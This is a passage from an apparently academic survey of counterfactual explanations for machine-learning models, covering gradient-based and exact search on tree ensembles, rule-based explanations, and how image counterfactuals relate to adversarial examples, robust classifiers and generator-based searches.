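Amounts are in thousands of pounds, and σ (sigma) sets how steeply the share changes at the threshold. The applicant now reaches every leaf to some degree, and each leaf's weight is the product of the shares along the path to it. When σ is 1, she passes the income test with a share of 0.119 and the debt test with a share of 0.881.

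| Leaf | Weight |
|---|---|
| Refuse, income too low | 0.881 |
| Refuse, income high enough but debt too high | 0.014 |
| Approve | 0.105 |

The copy multiplies each leaf's prediction by its weight and adds up the results, so its score for approval is 0.105. When there are several trees, it adds up their scores for each class, using the weights that the trees have in the original ensemble. The original then simply picks the class with the highest total, which is another step without a slope. The copy uses a softmax function instead:

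probability of class y = exp(τ · total for y) / sum of exp(τ · total) over all classes

A larger τ (tau) brings the leading class's softmax output closer to 1 and the others closer to 0. The softmax never changes which class leads, but it gives the vote a gradient.

At the applicant's current income and debt, the approval score rises by 0.092 for each extra £1,000 of income and by 0.013 for each £1,000 of debt repaid. Plain gradient steps would therefore raise her income about seven times as fast as they cut her debt. She was in fact refused because of her income. The small slope for debt comes entirely from the copy, since the real rule treats debts of £8,000 and £7,000 alike.

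A steeper copy is more accurate but harder to search. With σ at 5, her score falls to about 0.00005 and the slope for income to about 0.0002, which leaves almost no gradient. As σ and τ grow without limit, the copy becomes identical to the original and equally flat. The right steepness depends on the units and on how far people are from the thresholds, so no single value suits every model.

A gentler copy can give a different decision from the original. At an income of £30,100 and a debt of £8,000, the lender approves, but the copy with σ at 1 gives approval a score of only 0.46. The copy multiplies two shares, both below 1, which makes it too strict about rules joined by "and". It is also too lenient about rules joined by "or". If the lender required only one of the two conditions, someone with an income of £29,500 and a debt of £10,500 would fail both, yet the copy's score for approval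 would be 0.61.

FOCUS therefore uses both models in its formula:

[1 if f(x′) = f(x), otherwise 0] · f̃(y | x′) + β · d(x, x′)

Here f is the original model, f̃ is the copy, y is the original class, and β (beta) weights the distance. While the original model still predicts y, the gradient lowers the copy's probability for y. Once the original model predicts another class, the first term becomes zero whatever the copy's score, and the distance term moves the candidate back towards the factual. In Lucic and Haned's plots, the average distance rises until every record has a counterfactual, then starts to fall.

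The pull towards the original input can also move a successful candidate back across the threshold. FOCUS accepts a candidate only if the original model gives it a different class.

### How close the counterfactuals were

Lucic and Haned trained a single tree, a random forest and a boosted ensemble on each of four datasets, which covered wine quality, loan defaults, reoffending and online shopping. Some of the forests had 500 trees. They compared FOCUS with one other method in 36 settings, using three distance measures, and with a second method in six more. FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every record in all 42 settings.

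This perfect score is partly due to how they tuned σ, τ, β and the step size. They did this separately for each case, looking for values that gave every record a valid counterfactual. The result shows that such values exist, but someone who applies FOCUS to a new model would have to tune these settings again.

The comparison method in the 36 settings was Feature Tweaking, a gradient-free method that Tolomei and colleagues introduced in 2017. It searches each tree for leaves that predict a different class. For each such leaf, it moves the features on the path just past their thresholds, so that the record lands there. It then keeps the result nearest to the original record. This always changes one tree's answer, but the other trees may outvote it. On two of the boosted ensembles, Feature Tweaking did not find a counterfactual for every record.

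FOCUS was significantly closer to the factual in 20 settings and significantly farther away in 8. Sorting the settings by distance makes the result look less one-sided:

| Distance | FOCUS closer | FOCUS farther | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Manhattan | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cosine | 11 | 1 | 0 |

More than half of FOCUS's wins came from cosine distance, which measures the angle between two records and ignores their overall size. Doubling every feature gives a cosine distance of zero, so changing a feature can reduce the distance even when no test requires the change. Feature Tweaking never makes these extra changes. That suits the other two distances, where FOCUS had nine wins and seven losses.

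FOCUS's results also depend on the type of model. On single trees, it never had a significant win under the straight-line or Manhattan distance. Feature Tweaking already tries every suitable leaf of a single tree, so it finds almost exactly the nearest counterfactual. FOCUS's straight-line changes were between 11% and 19% longer on three of the four datasets, which is a fair estimate of how much distance is added by following a smooth copy when a simple exact answer is available. On boosted ensembles, where changing one tree is often not enough, FOCUS had ten wins and no losses.

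In the six remaining settings, FOCUS is compared with DACE, which Kanamori and colleagues introduced in 2020. DACE uses mixed-integer programming, which describes a problem using linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For example, an unknown might be 1 if the record lands in a certain leaf and 0 if it doesn't. DACE minimises a distance that accounts for correlations between features, plus a penalty for counterfactuals that are outliers among the training data.

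FOCUS's counterfactuals were significantly closer to the original records than DACE's in five of the six settings. In the sixth, a single decision tree predicting reoffending, the average distances didn't differ significantly, and FOCUS was closer for only 30% of people. DACE found counterfactuals for 10% to 45% of the records, and the comparison covers only those. It didn't run on the other six models, which were too large for the free version of the solver. The comparison measures only distance, but DACE accepts some extra distance to avoid outliers. So FOCUS was clearly better at covering every record, but the test doesn't show which method gives better explanations.

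Lucic and Haned also checked how often the smooth copy and the original model gave the same answer, and found agreement of 70% to 95%. They considered this reasonable, but 70% is not high when there are only two possible answers. Checking counterfactuals against the original model protects their validity, but doesn't guarantee that a search guided by the copy went in the best direction.

For one person in the loan data, the Manhattan version recommended raising the credit score by 62 points and reducing the share of available credit in use by 58. Both directions fit the trends the dataset's creators describe for these features. But the cosine version recommended increasing the percentage of accounts with a balance, while the version with DACE's distance recommended decreasing it. Both counterfactuals were valid, so neither direction alone describes how the forest uses that feature.

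### Finding the nearest counterfactual exactly

Flat steps are an obstacle for gradients, but other methods can exploit them. The lender's two thresholds divide all possible applicants into four rectangles. The decision is the same throughout each rectangle, and only one leads to approval. The calculation only has to find the nearest point in that rectangle, which has the same debt of £8,000 and an income just over £30,000.

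A real ensemble has far too many rectangles to check individually. Ten features with nine thresholds each would give ten billion. In her thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić (2022) argued for using gradients partly because shortcuts like Feature Tweaking may miss the nearest counterfactual, and integer programming can take an enormous amount of computation.

Recent work has made exact search much more practical. The method in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* chooses one interval between neighbouring thresholds for each numerical feature, rather than searching over individual values such as incomes. The search remains exact because the model treats all values in an interval the same. The method scores each interval by the distance from the factual to the interval's nearest edge. A constraint solver then combines these choices with the paths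 through the trees, and it discards whole groups of options that can't lead to the target class or can't improve on the best solution so far.

The same formula can keep a person's age fixed, allow a feature to move only upwards, or exclude outliers. Khouna and colleagues tested it against other exact methods on ten datasets and found it the best overall, although the other solvers were better for some kinds of forest. They class FOCUS as a heuristic, a method without a guarantee, and cite earlier comparisons showing that heuristics for trees can recommend changes more than ten times as large as necessary. That figure isn't specific to FOCUS.

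*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) does most of its computation in a preparation stage, before it explains any decision. It converts the forest into an equivalent set of labelled boxes, then sorts the boxes of each class into groups, and the groups into larger groups. To explain a decision, the search calculates the shortest possible distance to each group. If the closest box found so far is nearer than that, the search skips the group. When no group can contain a closer box, the answer is provably the nearest.

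For forests of 100 trees, each up to five tests deep, this took from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds per explanation. The preparation happens only once per model, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with depth. The experiments stopped at 100 trees, whereas FOCUS handled 500. FOCUS also accepts any distance measure with a usable gradient. Gradients may therefore still be worthwhile for very large ensembles or unusual distance measures, but for forests of moderate size, the exact method is fast enough that an approximate answer is hard to justify.

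Some questions still take much longer to answer, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which also uses a logical solver on boosted trees, allows up to five minutes per explanation. Once a counterfactual is available, though, the difference in score can be very simple to explain, because a boosted model adds up one leaf value per tree. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) subtracts these values for two records, which divides the difference between their scores exactly among the trees. In 2,060 tests, the error never exceeded 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is ordinary rounding error.

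Another option is to look up a similar person who got the target output. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) does this with handwritten loan rules. Alex earns $5,000 a month, pays $2,000 a month towards debts and has a credit score of 680. The rules refuse anyone who spends 35% or more of their income on debt, so they refuse Alex, who spends 40%. The explanation shows an approved applicant who spends 20% of their income on debt ($1,000 a month) and has a credit score of 700.

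Such an explanation is easy to produce and describes someone who could really exist, but it greatly overstates what Alex has to do. Payments just under $1,750 would satisfy the debt rule, and the credit score wasn't the reason for the refusal. When the rules are written down, reading the threshold from them is easier and more accurate than looking for a neighbour.

### Rules that use the output of a neural network

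In some systems, a neural network recognises things in an image and a set of rules determines the conclusion. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for traffic signs. The network estimates the probabilities of various colours, shapes, symbols and texts. A rule might then classify a red circle with a slash as "no entry".

The rules form a probabilistic circuit, a model of the same family as Shao and Kersting's sum-product network. Each rule multiplies its conditions together, and the circuit adds up the rules, weighted by how often each one held in the training data. (The circuit can also learn its structure from data.) To classify an image, the system considers every combination of attributes:

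P(class | image) = Σ P(class | attributes) · P(attribute 1 | image) · P(attribute 2 | image) · …

Sums and products have slopes, so the method doesn't need a smooth copy of the circuit. The counterfactual search keeps the image and the circuit fixed and changes the attribute probabilities. At each step, it moves them in the direction that raises the logarithm of the target class's probability fastest. The new values may no longer add up to 1, so the method, called projected gradient ascent, then projects them onto the nearest set of valid probabilities.

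One task is to add two handwritten digits. In one example, the system misread a 9 as a 4 and returned 11 instead of 16. Suppose the network gives the first digit a probability of 1 of being a 7, and the second a probability of 0.7 of being a 4 and 0.3 of being a 9. A sum of 16 requires a 9, so the probability of 16 is also 0.3. The slope of its logarithm is 1/0.3, or about 3.33, with respect to the probability of a 9, and zero with respect to the probability of a 4. With a step size of 0.06, the probability of a 9 rises to 0.5. The two probabilities now add up to 1.2, so the projection subtracts 0.1 from each, which leaves 0.4 for the 9 and 0.6 for the 4. After two more steps, the probability of a 9 is 0.54 and the answer becomes 16.

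This explanation describes the real circuit instead of an approximation, but it covers only part of the system. It identifies the second digit as the problem without showing which pen strokes led the network to classify it as a 4. MYCIN's explanations had a similar limit, because a person supplied the microscope results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition network remains a black box and might, for example, use the background of a photograph to estimate an attribute. There may also be no image that would produce the adjusted probabilities, so the result is a counterfactual only for the circuit, not for the whole system.

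The target in these experiments was always the correct label of an image the system had got wrong. This is useful for debugging, but it requires knowing the correct answer. The search starts from the network's own estimates, but the formula has no distance term, so it doesn't reward small changes. The search corrected most errors on digits and traffic signs, and fewer on photographs of faces and animals.

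The design can also reduce accuracy. With handwritten rules, the system classified 99.9% of traffic signs correctly, as did an ordinary neural network. On animals, its accuracy was only 69%, compared with 93% for the ordinary network. A circuit that learned its structure from data reached 87%.

### Rules about which changes to allow

Rules can also describe what a person could realistically change. *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to explain a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The rules fix age and sex. They allow education to move by one level, occupation to change according to a list of plausible career moves, and weekly hours to change by 5 or 10.

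PACE uses a logical solver instead of gradients. The solver lists every permitted combination with one changed feature, and PACE runs the network on them to see whether any flips the prediction. If none does, the solver moves on to combinations with more changes. For 1,000 people, the researchers compared PACE with several other methods, including DiCE and a simplified version of the 2017 gradient search.

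| Method | People with a valid counterfactual | Counterfactuals that obey the rules |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% |
| Simplified 2017 search | 13.1% | 0.8% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% |
| Unrestricted random search | 77.8% | 2.7% |

PACE considers only changes that the rules permit, so it always gets a perfect score for obeying them. In a further test on 200 people, random search among the permitted changes found counterfactuals for 29.5%, the same share as PACE. Iakovets and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from the rules. The systematic search helped only when they loosened the rules. With about 700 permitted options per person, it found counterfactuals for 77% of people, compared with 67% for a random sample of 80 options.

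Because PACE lists the permitted options, its low validity suggests that most people had no realistic change available that would alter the prediction. A lender might want to know this about its model. A failed gradient search is weaker evidence, because the search may have stopped in a local minimum or taken steps that were too short.

But formal rules aren't always sensible. PACE's rules allow someone to go from a bachelor's degree back to a lower qualification, and to gain a degree without getting older. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) gives an example of a constraint that would prevent the second problem: if education rises to a higher degree, age must rise by at least four years.

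### Getting rules from counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives one approved input, but an applicant may find a range more useful. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues call such a range a counterfactual rule. In their example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000 and is refused. One counterfactual rule grants the loan to anyone over 25 who asks for at most 5,000. Another grants it to a clerk who owns a car.

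The LORE method needs only the model's outputs. It generates applicants similar to the refused one using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, and aims for about half to get the same decision and half the opposite one. It then trains a small decision tree on them. The applicant's path through this tree explains the refusal, and the paths to approval that conflict with the fewest of the applicant's features become the counterfactual rules. The small tree is a surrogate for the original model, so its rules may have exceptions in that model. If the original model is itself a tree, each approved box is already a counterfactual rule without exceptions.

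People may also want a rule for the refusal, because it shows that the lender treats others the same way. Geng and colleagues describe a customer who learns that she needs a higher income, although another who earns the same as she does got a loan. The advice may be correct, because the customers differ in other ways, but it seems unfair. A rule such as "everyone with these features gets a refusal" addresses that complaint, provided it has no exceptions.

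Checking a rule for exceptions is much harder than finding a counterfactual, which requires only one approved input. With 34 features, a rule that fixes 10 of them leaves 24 free, and it must hold for every combination of their values. Geng and colleagues make the task easier with a duality theorem. They prove that every counterfactual breaks at least one condition of any rule without exceptions. Otherwise the rule would apply to the counterfactual and the model would have to refuse it, but a counterfactual is an input that the model approves.

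For the lender at the start of this section, an income of £30,100 and a debt of £8,000 is a counterfactual. It differs from the original applicant only in that the income is higher. So every rule that explains her refusal must include "income is at most £28,000", and this condition is sufficient by itself. The rule is narrower than the actual threshold of £30,000 because the method builds its conditions from the applicant's own values.

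With more features, the algorithm builds the rule in stages. One of their examples is a 50-year-old with four accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The algorithm first tries the rule "aged 50 or under, with at least four accounts".

1. The algorithm looks for counterfactuals that satisfy this rule. It finds one with five accounts and an income of 900, and another with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000.
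2. It lists the conditions that each one breaks. The five-account counterfactual breaks "at most four accounts" and "income at most 500". The low-debt counterfactual breaks "income at most 500" and "debt at least 10,000".
3. It looks for the smallest addition that excludes both. "Income at most 500" does so alone.
4. It adds this condition and searches again. If there are no more counterfactuals, it accepts the rule.

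A gradient method could do the searching in principle, but Geng and colleagues chose GeCo, which uses a genetic algorithm. They tested 13 counterfactual methods, including FOCUS and the 2017 search, and found that only GeCo reliably handled flexible constraints without changing features unnecessarily. This matters more here than finding the nearest input, because their algorithm adds new constraints at every stage.

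To test the approach, they generated 1,000 artificial classifiers, each consisting of a known rule with up to eight conditions. Both of their counterfactual-based algorithms recovered the exact rule every time. On real income data, two older methods, Anchor and MinSetCover, produced rules with exceptions in 87% and 97% of cases, while the new algorithms apparently never did. The second result is weaker evidence because GeCo both helped build the new rules and searched for exceptions to them.

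The algorithm accepts a rule when the search finds no counterfactual, but one may still exist. For two neural networks, between 1% and 23% of the rules had exceptions, which the researchers attribute to GeCo's instability. A gradient search can also miss counterfactuals. For a tree ensemble, an exact solver could prove that a rule has no exceptions by showing that no approved input satisfies it.

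## Why does the same search on an image often give a meaningless change?

A loan application contains a few numbers that a gradient search can change, and each means something to the applicant. A photograph contains many thousands, and the search can usually change the label a classifier assigns it by altering almost all of them by amounts too small to see. The new image looks identical to the original, so it doesn't seem to explain anything. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, because an attacker could use it to fool the classifier.

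### How tiny changes add up

Suppose that a classifier's score is linear: it multiplies each pixel value by a weight w and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by ε (epsilon) in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The sum has one term per pixel, so it grows with the size of the image while ε stays the same.

A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, scaled here to between 0 and 1. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, the absolute weights add up to 1,200. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. Changing every value by that much, each in the direction that raises the score, adds 4.7 to the score, which is enough to move the output of a sigmoid function from 9% to 91%. With weights of the same size, the same change to a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels adds only 0.03. Adding 4.7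 to the digit's score would require changing every pixel by 0.6, which would be easy to see.

Random noise of the same strength typically moves the photograph's score by only about 0.014. It raises and lowers pixel values without regard to the signs of the weights, so the effects mostly cancel out. A gradient-based change avoids this cancellation because the gradient gives the right sign for every pixel.

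Straight-line distance favours this kind of change. The invisible change to the photograph has a length of about 1.4. Moving a single value from 0 to 1 has a length of 1 but raises the score by only 0.01.

Attackers and explainers can therefore end up with the same input. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the 2017 search with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. For a linear score f and a target score s, all three can return

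x′ = x + w · (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For the loan model that uses income and debt, DeepFool would give exactly the nearest counterfactual found earlier. (Pawelczyk and colleagues name a particular non-zero weight on distance at which the 2017 search matches the attacks. By their own formula, though, the match becomes exact only as that weight goes to zero.) They also show that one explanation method and one attack that both search a generator's code have the same objective, if they use the same generator and may change every feature.

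Neural networks aren't linear, and researchers disagree about why they are so easy to fool. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the main theories. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the networks' largely linear behaviour, as in the sum above. Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a network easy to fool, and argued that the decision boundary runs very close to the real data. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the invisible patterns are real features of the training images that predict the label well, although people don't use them.

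### Is an invisible change an explanation?

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues described DeepFool's result as "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why it makes a poor explanation. Adversarial attacks tend to use distances that favour small changes to many variables. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't describe a possible world. They considered it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close to the original image, and concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for photographs.

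Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Earlier attacks had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, the sparsest change possible. Others had worked after someone printed the altered image and photographed it with a cheap camera, so it is hard to call such images impossible. They argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. A person can understand income as a reason, but not the brightness of one pixel. In their view, explaining an image classifier requires finding out what its hidden layers represent.

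Freiesleben instead separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples by whether the input must be misclassified. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different output, whether or not that output is correct. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but only has to be reasonably close to the original. A classifier that is always right would therefore have no adversarial examples, though a search could still find a counterfactual by turning a 3 into a similar-looking 9.

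Another proposal is to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by purpose, since an attacker wants to hide the change and an explainer wants to show it. Freiesleben objects that a definition shouldn't depend on what someone intends to do with the input. In one of his examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. The example is also a problem for Browne and Swift's view, because the number of pets is a meaningful feature.

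Freiesleben's definitions settle the terminology better than the others, but a photograph with an invisible change can be both a counterfactual (the closest input with a different output) and an adversarial example (a misclassified input). He reserves "counterfactual explanation" for a counterfactual presented so that a person can understand it. The invisible change is still good evidence about the model, because it shows that the output can depend on patterns nobody can see. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the model learned those patterns from real data. This helps a developer test the classifier's security, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on the cat's ears or on the sofa behind it.

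### Training the classifier to resist small changes

One remedy is to use a classifier trained to resist small changes. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the changed image correctly. If the score is linear and each pixel can change by up to ε, the worst change lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Thousands of small weights on invisible patterns then lower this lead by more than they raise it.

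*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) treats this robustness as a requirement for making counterfactuals by changing pixels directly. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) notes that attacks on ordinary classifiers produce imperceptible noise, whereas attacks on robust classifiers produce visibly meaningful changes.

In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) ran the same search on an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet50, and on two robust versions of it. On the ordinary classifier, the search reached high confidence in the target class without adding anything recognisable, while on the robust versions it had to add features of that class to do so. The strength of the robust training matters too. In tests with small images, training against very slight changes wasn't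 enough, and training against the largest ones brought back some artefacts.

Their search reverses the usual arrangement. It fixes how far the image may move and then looks for the highest confidence in the target class:

maximise log p(target | x′), with (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ r

Every pixel must also stay between black and white. The budget r is easier to interpret than λ, but the result is no longer the nearest counterfactual. If r is too small, the search may not change the class.

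The exponent p determines how the search divides the budget among the pixels. When p is 2 (straight-line distance), each pixel's change is proportional to its slope, so a pixel with ten times the slope changes ten times as much. When p is 1.5, it changes a hundred times as much. When p is 1 (Manhattan distance), the search gives the whole budget to the pixels with the largest slopes until they reach the limit of their range. In practice, p = 2 altered the background as well as the object, and p = 1 left isolated pixels in unnatural colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose 1.5 as a compromise.

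The search uses a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm because no efficient projection is available for p = 1.5. At each step, it computes the gradient, finds the image within the budget that would be best if the gradient were the same everywhere, and moves part of the way towards that image. A weighted average of two images within the budget is also within the budget, so the search never needs a projection.

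Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged the results for 94 images. The table gives the share of judgements in which they said each version had a given quality.

| Distance | Realistic | Adds meaningful features | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| p = 1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| p = 2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The images made with the compromise were significantly more realistic and subtle than those made with straight-line distance, and about equally meaningful. Even so, the participants called only 38% of the compromise's images realistic.

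### Does the robust classifier explain the ordinary one?

A robust classifier has different weights from the ordinary one and makes different decisions. In the study by Boreiko and colleagues, the robust ResNet50 labelled 57.5% of test images correctly and the ordinary one 76.0%. If a company uses the ordinary classifier, a counterfactual for the robust one explains a model that the company doesn't use. Freiesleben raises the same concern about surrogates in general, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model and not just succeed, as an attack does.

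The robust classifier can provide a hypothesis. When Boreiko and colleagues searched for counterfactuals in the class "Granny Smith", the search kept adding something like text to the images. Almost none of the training images of these apples contained ordinary text, but 90 of the 1,300 had a watermark, and 53 of those watermarks were from the picture agency iStockphoto. The researchers then added an imitation of that watermark to test images and ran three classifiers on them. Precision here is the share of images a classifier labels "Granny Smith" that do show one.

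| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0% | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% | 90.3% | 68.3% |

Both ordinary classifiers had the flaw, and precision fell more than twice as much in the ordinary ResNet50 as in the robust one that had revealed it. This second test makes the finding convincing. The flaw probably came from the training images, so it is not surprising that several classifiers shared it. A robust substitute might never show a flaw that comes from one network's own training, and adversarial training is meant to remove sensitivity to invisible patterns.

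### Changing the backward pass

PullbackAscent keeps the ordinary classifier and changes how the search computes its direction. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue that the input gradient is noisy partly because many units in a network behave like switches. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero. When the gradient is computed backward through the network, it passes through a unit whose input was positive and stops at one whose input was negative, however close to zero the input was.

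Their method replaces the switch with a share between 0 and 1, but only in the backward pass. In its simplest form, a unit with an input of −0.1 lets 46% of the signal through instead of none, and a unit with an input of +0.1 lets 54% through instead of all of it. This roughly approximates an average over similar images, for which some of the switches would be in the other position. The method also softens max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. In layers that are already smooth, such as attention, it treats the network's current settings as fixed and doesn't differentiate through them.

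The search moves the image a fixed distance in the resulting direction, recomputes the direction at the new image, and repeats this three to ten times. After ten steps towards "ostrich", photographs that originally had no ostriches contained recognisable necks, eyes and beaks. Ten steps along the ordinary gradient mostly produced noise.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the new backward pass on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They substituted it for the gradient in four explanation methods and compared each modified method with the original on five measures. The modified version scored better in 46 of the 60 comparisons. However, these scores are for maps of which pixels matter, and the researchers compared the counterfactual images only by eye.

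Because the forward pass stays the same, anyone can run the real classifier on the changed photograph and check whether the counterfactual is valid, which is an advantage over substituting a robust classifier. But the new direction isn't the gradient of the real score, so following it doesn't guarantee a higher score, and the formula doesn't favor small changes. If adding an ostrich's neck flips the label, the classifier does respond to the neck. The ordinary gradient may flip the same label with a much smaller, invisible change, though, so the neck is not necessarily the nearest counterfactual.

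### Measuring distance with a robust network

Freiesleben left open whether a better distance would yield fewer adversarial examples. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that it would. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), explains an ordinary classifier and uses a robust network only to measure distance. It searches the latent code of StyleGAN, an image generator, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce.

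The distance between two images depends on how differently the robust network responds to them. For a tiny step dz in the code, the squared length is

dzᵀ G dz, where G = J_gᵀ (Σ cₖ Jₖᵀ Jₖ) J_g

J_g is the table of slopes from the code to the pixels, and Jₖ is the table from the pixels to the k-th chosen layer of the robust network. The constant cₖ stops large layers from dominating. A change that barely affects the robust network's activations therefore has almost no length, while a change to the shape of an animal's muzzle has a considerable length. Zaher and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the slopes of robust networks tend to follow the ways real images differ, and that distances between these networks' activations match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

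The method looks for a whole path from the factual to the counterfactual:

1. It encodes the factual and a real image of the target class, and draws a straight line between the two codes, divided into ten steps.
2. It holds both ends still and adjusts the points between them for 200 gradient steps, to minimise the sum of the squared lengths. Squaring favours short, even paths: two steps of 5 add up to 50, while steps of 2 and 8 add up to 68.
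3. It releases the far end and minimises the same sum plus λ times the classifier's error on that end, for another 300 steps. λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.
4. Each time λ grows, it cuts the path back to the point nearest the factual that the classifier already assigns to the target class, and adds new points to restore the number of steps.

A search that starts at the factual often stops at an adversarial example close to it. Starting from a real image of the target class keeps the search away from these examples. Counterfactuals found from 15 different target images differed from each other by only about 20% to 30% as much as random images of the target class do.

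Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other searches of the generator's code on images of animals, human faces, and healthy and diseased plant leaves. The table shows the results for animals. The realism score compares the counterfactuals with real images of the target class. The margin is positive if a counterfactual is closer to real images of the target class than to images of other classes. Both measures use the activations of a robust network.

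| Search | Pixel distance (lower is better) | Realism score (lower is better) | Margin (higher is better) | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and pixel distance | 0.73 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Classifier only | 1.49 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Geometry from pixels | 1.32 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Geometry from an ordinary classifier | 1.45 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

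The first row is the closest to the 2017 search. It had the smallest pixel distance and the highest validity, but also the worst realism and margin, so a generator alone doesn't prevent adversarial examples. PCG leads on realism and margin partly because it optimises a robust network's distances, and a robust network also computes these two scores. Zaher and colleagues reduced this bias by using a different robust network for the scoring, and PCG also led on realism when an ordinary network computed the score (8.3, against 12.7 for the next best). The size of the lead is less certain, because a separate test of PCG's default settings gives a margin of 0.42 instead of 0.74, and the researchers had to write their own versions of the two competing geometry-based methods, whose original code was not public.

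They also tried the classifier-only search on a robust classifier. In that test, the search's realism score improved from 39.7 to 16.6, compared with 9.4 for PCG on an ordinary classifier. Robust training accounts for much of the improvement in image quality, but PCG scored better without replacing the model it was meant to explain.

Generating an explanation takes 3.4 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and training a new generator takes about 140 hours. The robust network learned from ordinary photographs and resists only small changes, so Zaher and colleagues warn that its distances become less trustworthy for very different images or long paths. Medical scans, for example, would probably need their own robust network.

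PCG's counterfactuals are valid for the ordinary classifier, but they give a selective picture of how it decides. The generator and the robust network determine which changes count as small, and the classifier mainly determines where along the path the label flips. If the classifier also relies on patterns that the robust network is insensitive to, PCG is unlikely to reveal them. The first row of the table suggests that it does, because the ordinary classifiers gave the target label to 98% of the images in that row, even though most still resembled the original class more than the target.

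## How do image generators make counterfactuals realistic, and at what cost?

Changing an image along a classifier's gradient can raise its score for a target class, but the result may no longer look like a photograph. An image generator trained on real photographs can help keep it realistic. Usually, the generator limits which images the search can produce, and the classifier's gradient sets the direction of the search. The resulting counterfactuals look much more natural than those from a search over pixels, but they take more computation, and it is harder to tell which changes affected the classifier's output.

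### Searching a generator's code

One of the older kinds of generator is the variational autoencoder (VAE). This is an autoencoder whose training also pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve, so that its second half, the decoder, turns most codes near the centre into plausible images. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, give the usual formula for searching these codes:

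minimise over z: ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · c(x, G(z))

Here z is the code, G is the decoder, ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target, and c penalises distance from the factual. REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a well-known search of this kind. It decodes the current code, runs the classifier on the resulting image, and backpropagates the loss through the classifier to the pixels, then through the decoder to the code. It then adjusts the code and repeats. The counterfactual is a new image decoded from the final code rather than an edited copy of the factual.

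Passing the gradient through the decoder suppresses changes that are rare in real images. Suppose an image has only two features, and real images vary a lot in feature A but hardly at all in feature B. The decoder produces A by multiplying one code number by 10, and B by multiplying another by 0.1. The classifier's score rises by 1 for each unit of A and by 5 for each unit of B, so a gradient step taken directly on the image would change B five times as much as A. But the score's slope with respect to the code is 10 for A's number (10 × 1) and 0.5 for B's (0.1 × 5). The decoder then multiplies a step in those proportions by 10 and 0.1 again, so A changes by 100 for every 0.05 that B changes.

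The search therefore barely changes the feature that the classifier is most sensitive to. This is what the designers want if B is invisible noise, but if B is a real weakness of the classifier, the counterfactual won't show it.

A VAE's code is much shorter than the image, so decoding loses detail and tends to blur the picture even if the search changes nothing. Kirilenko and colleagues also warn that the search can move the code into regions that were rare in training, where the decoder may not produce a useful image.

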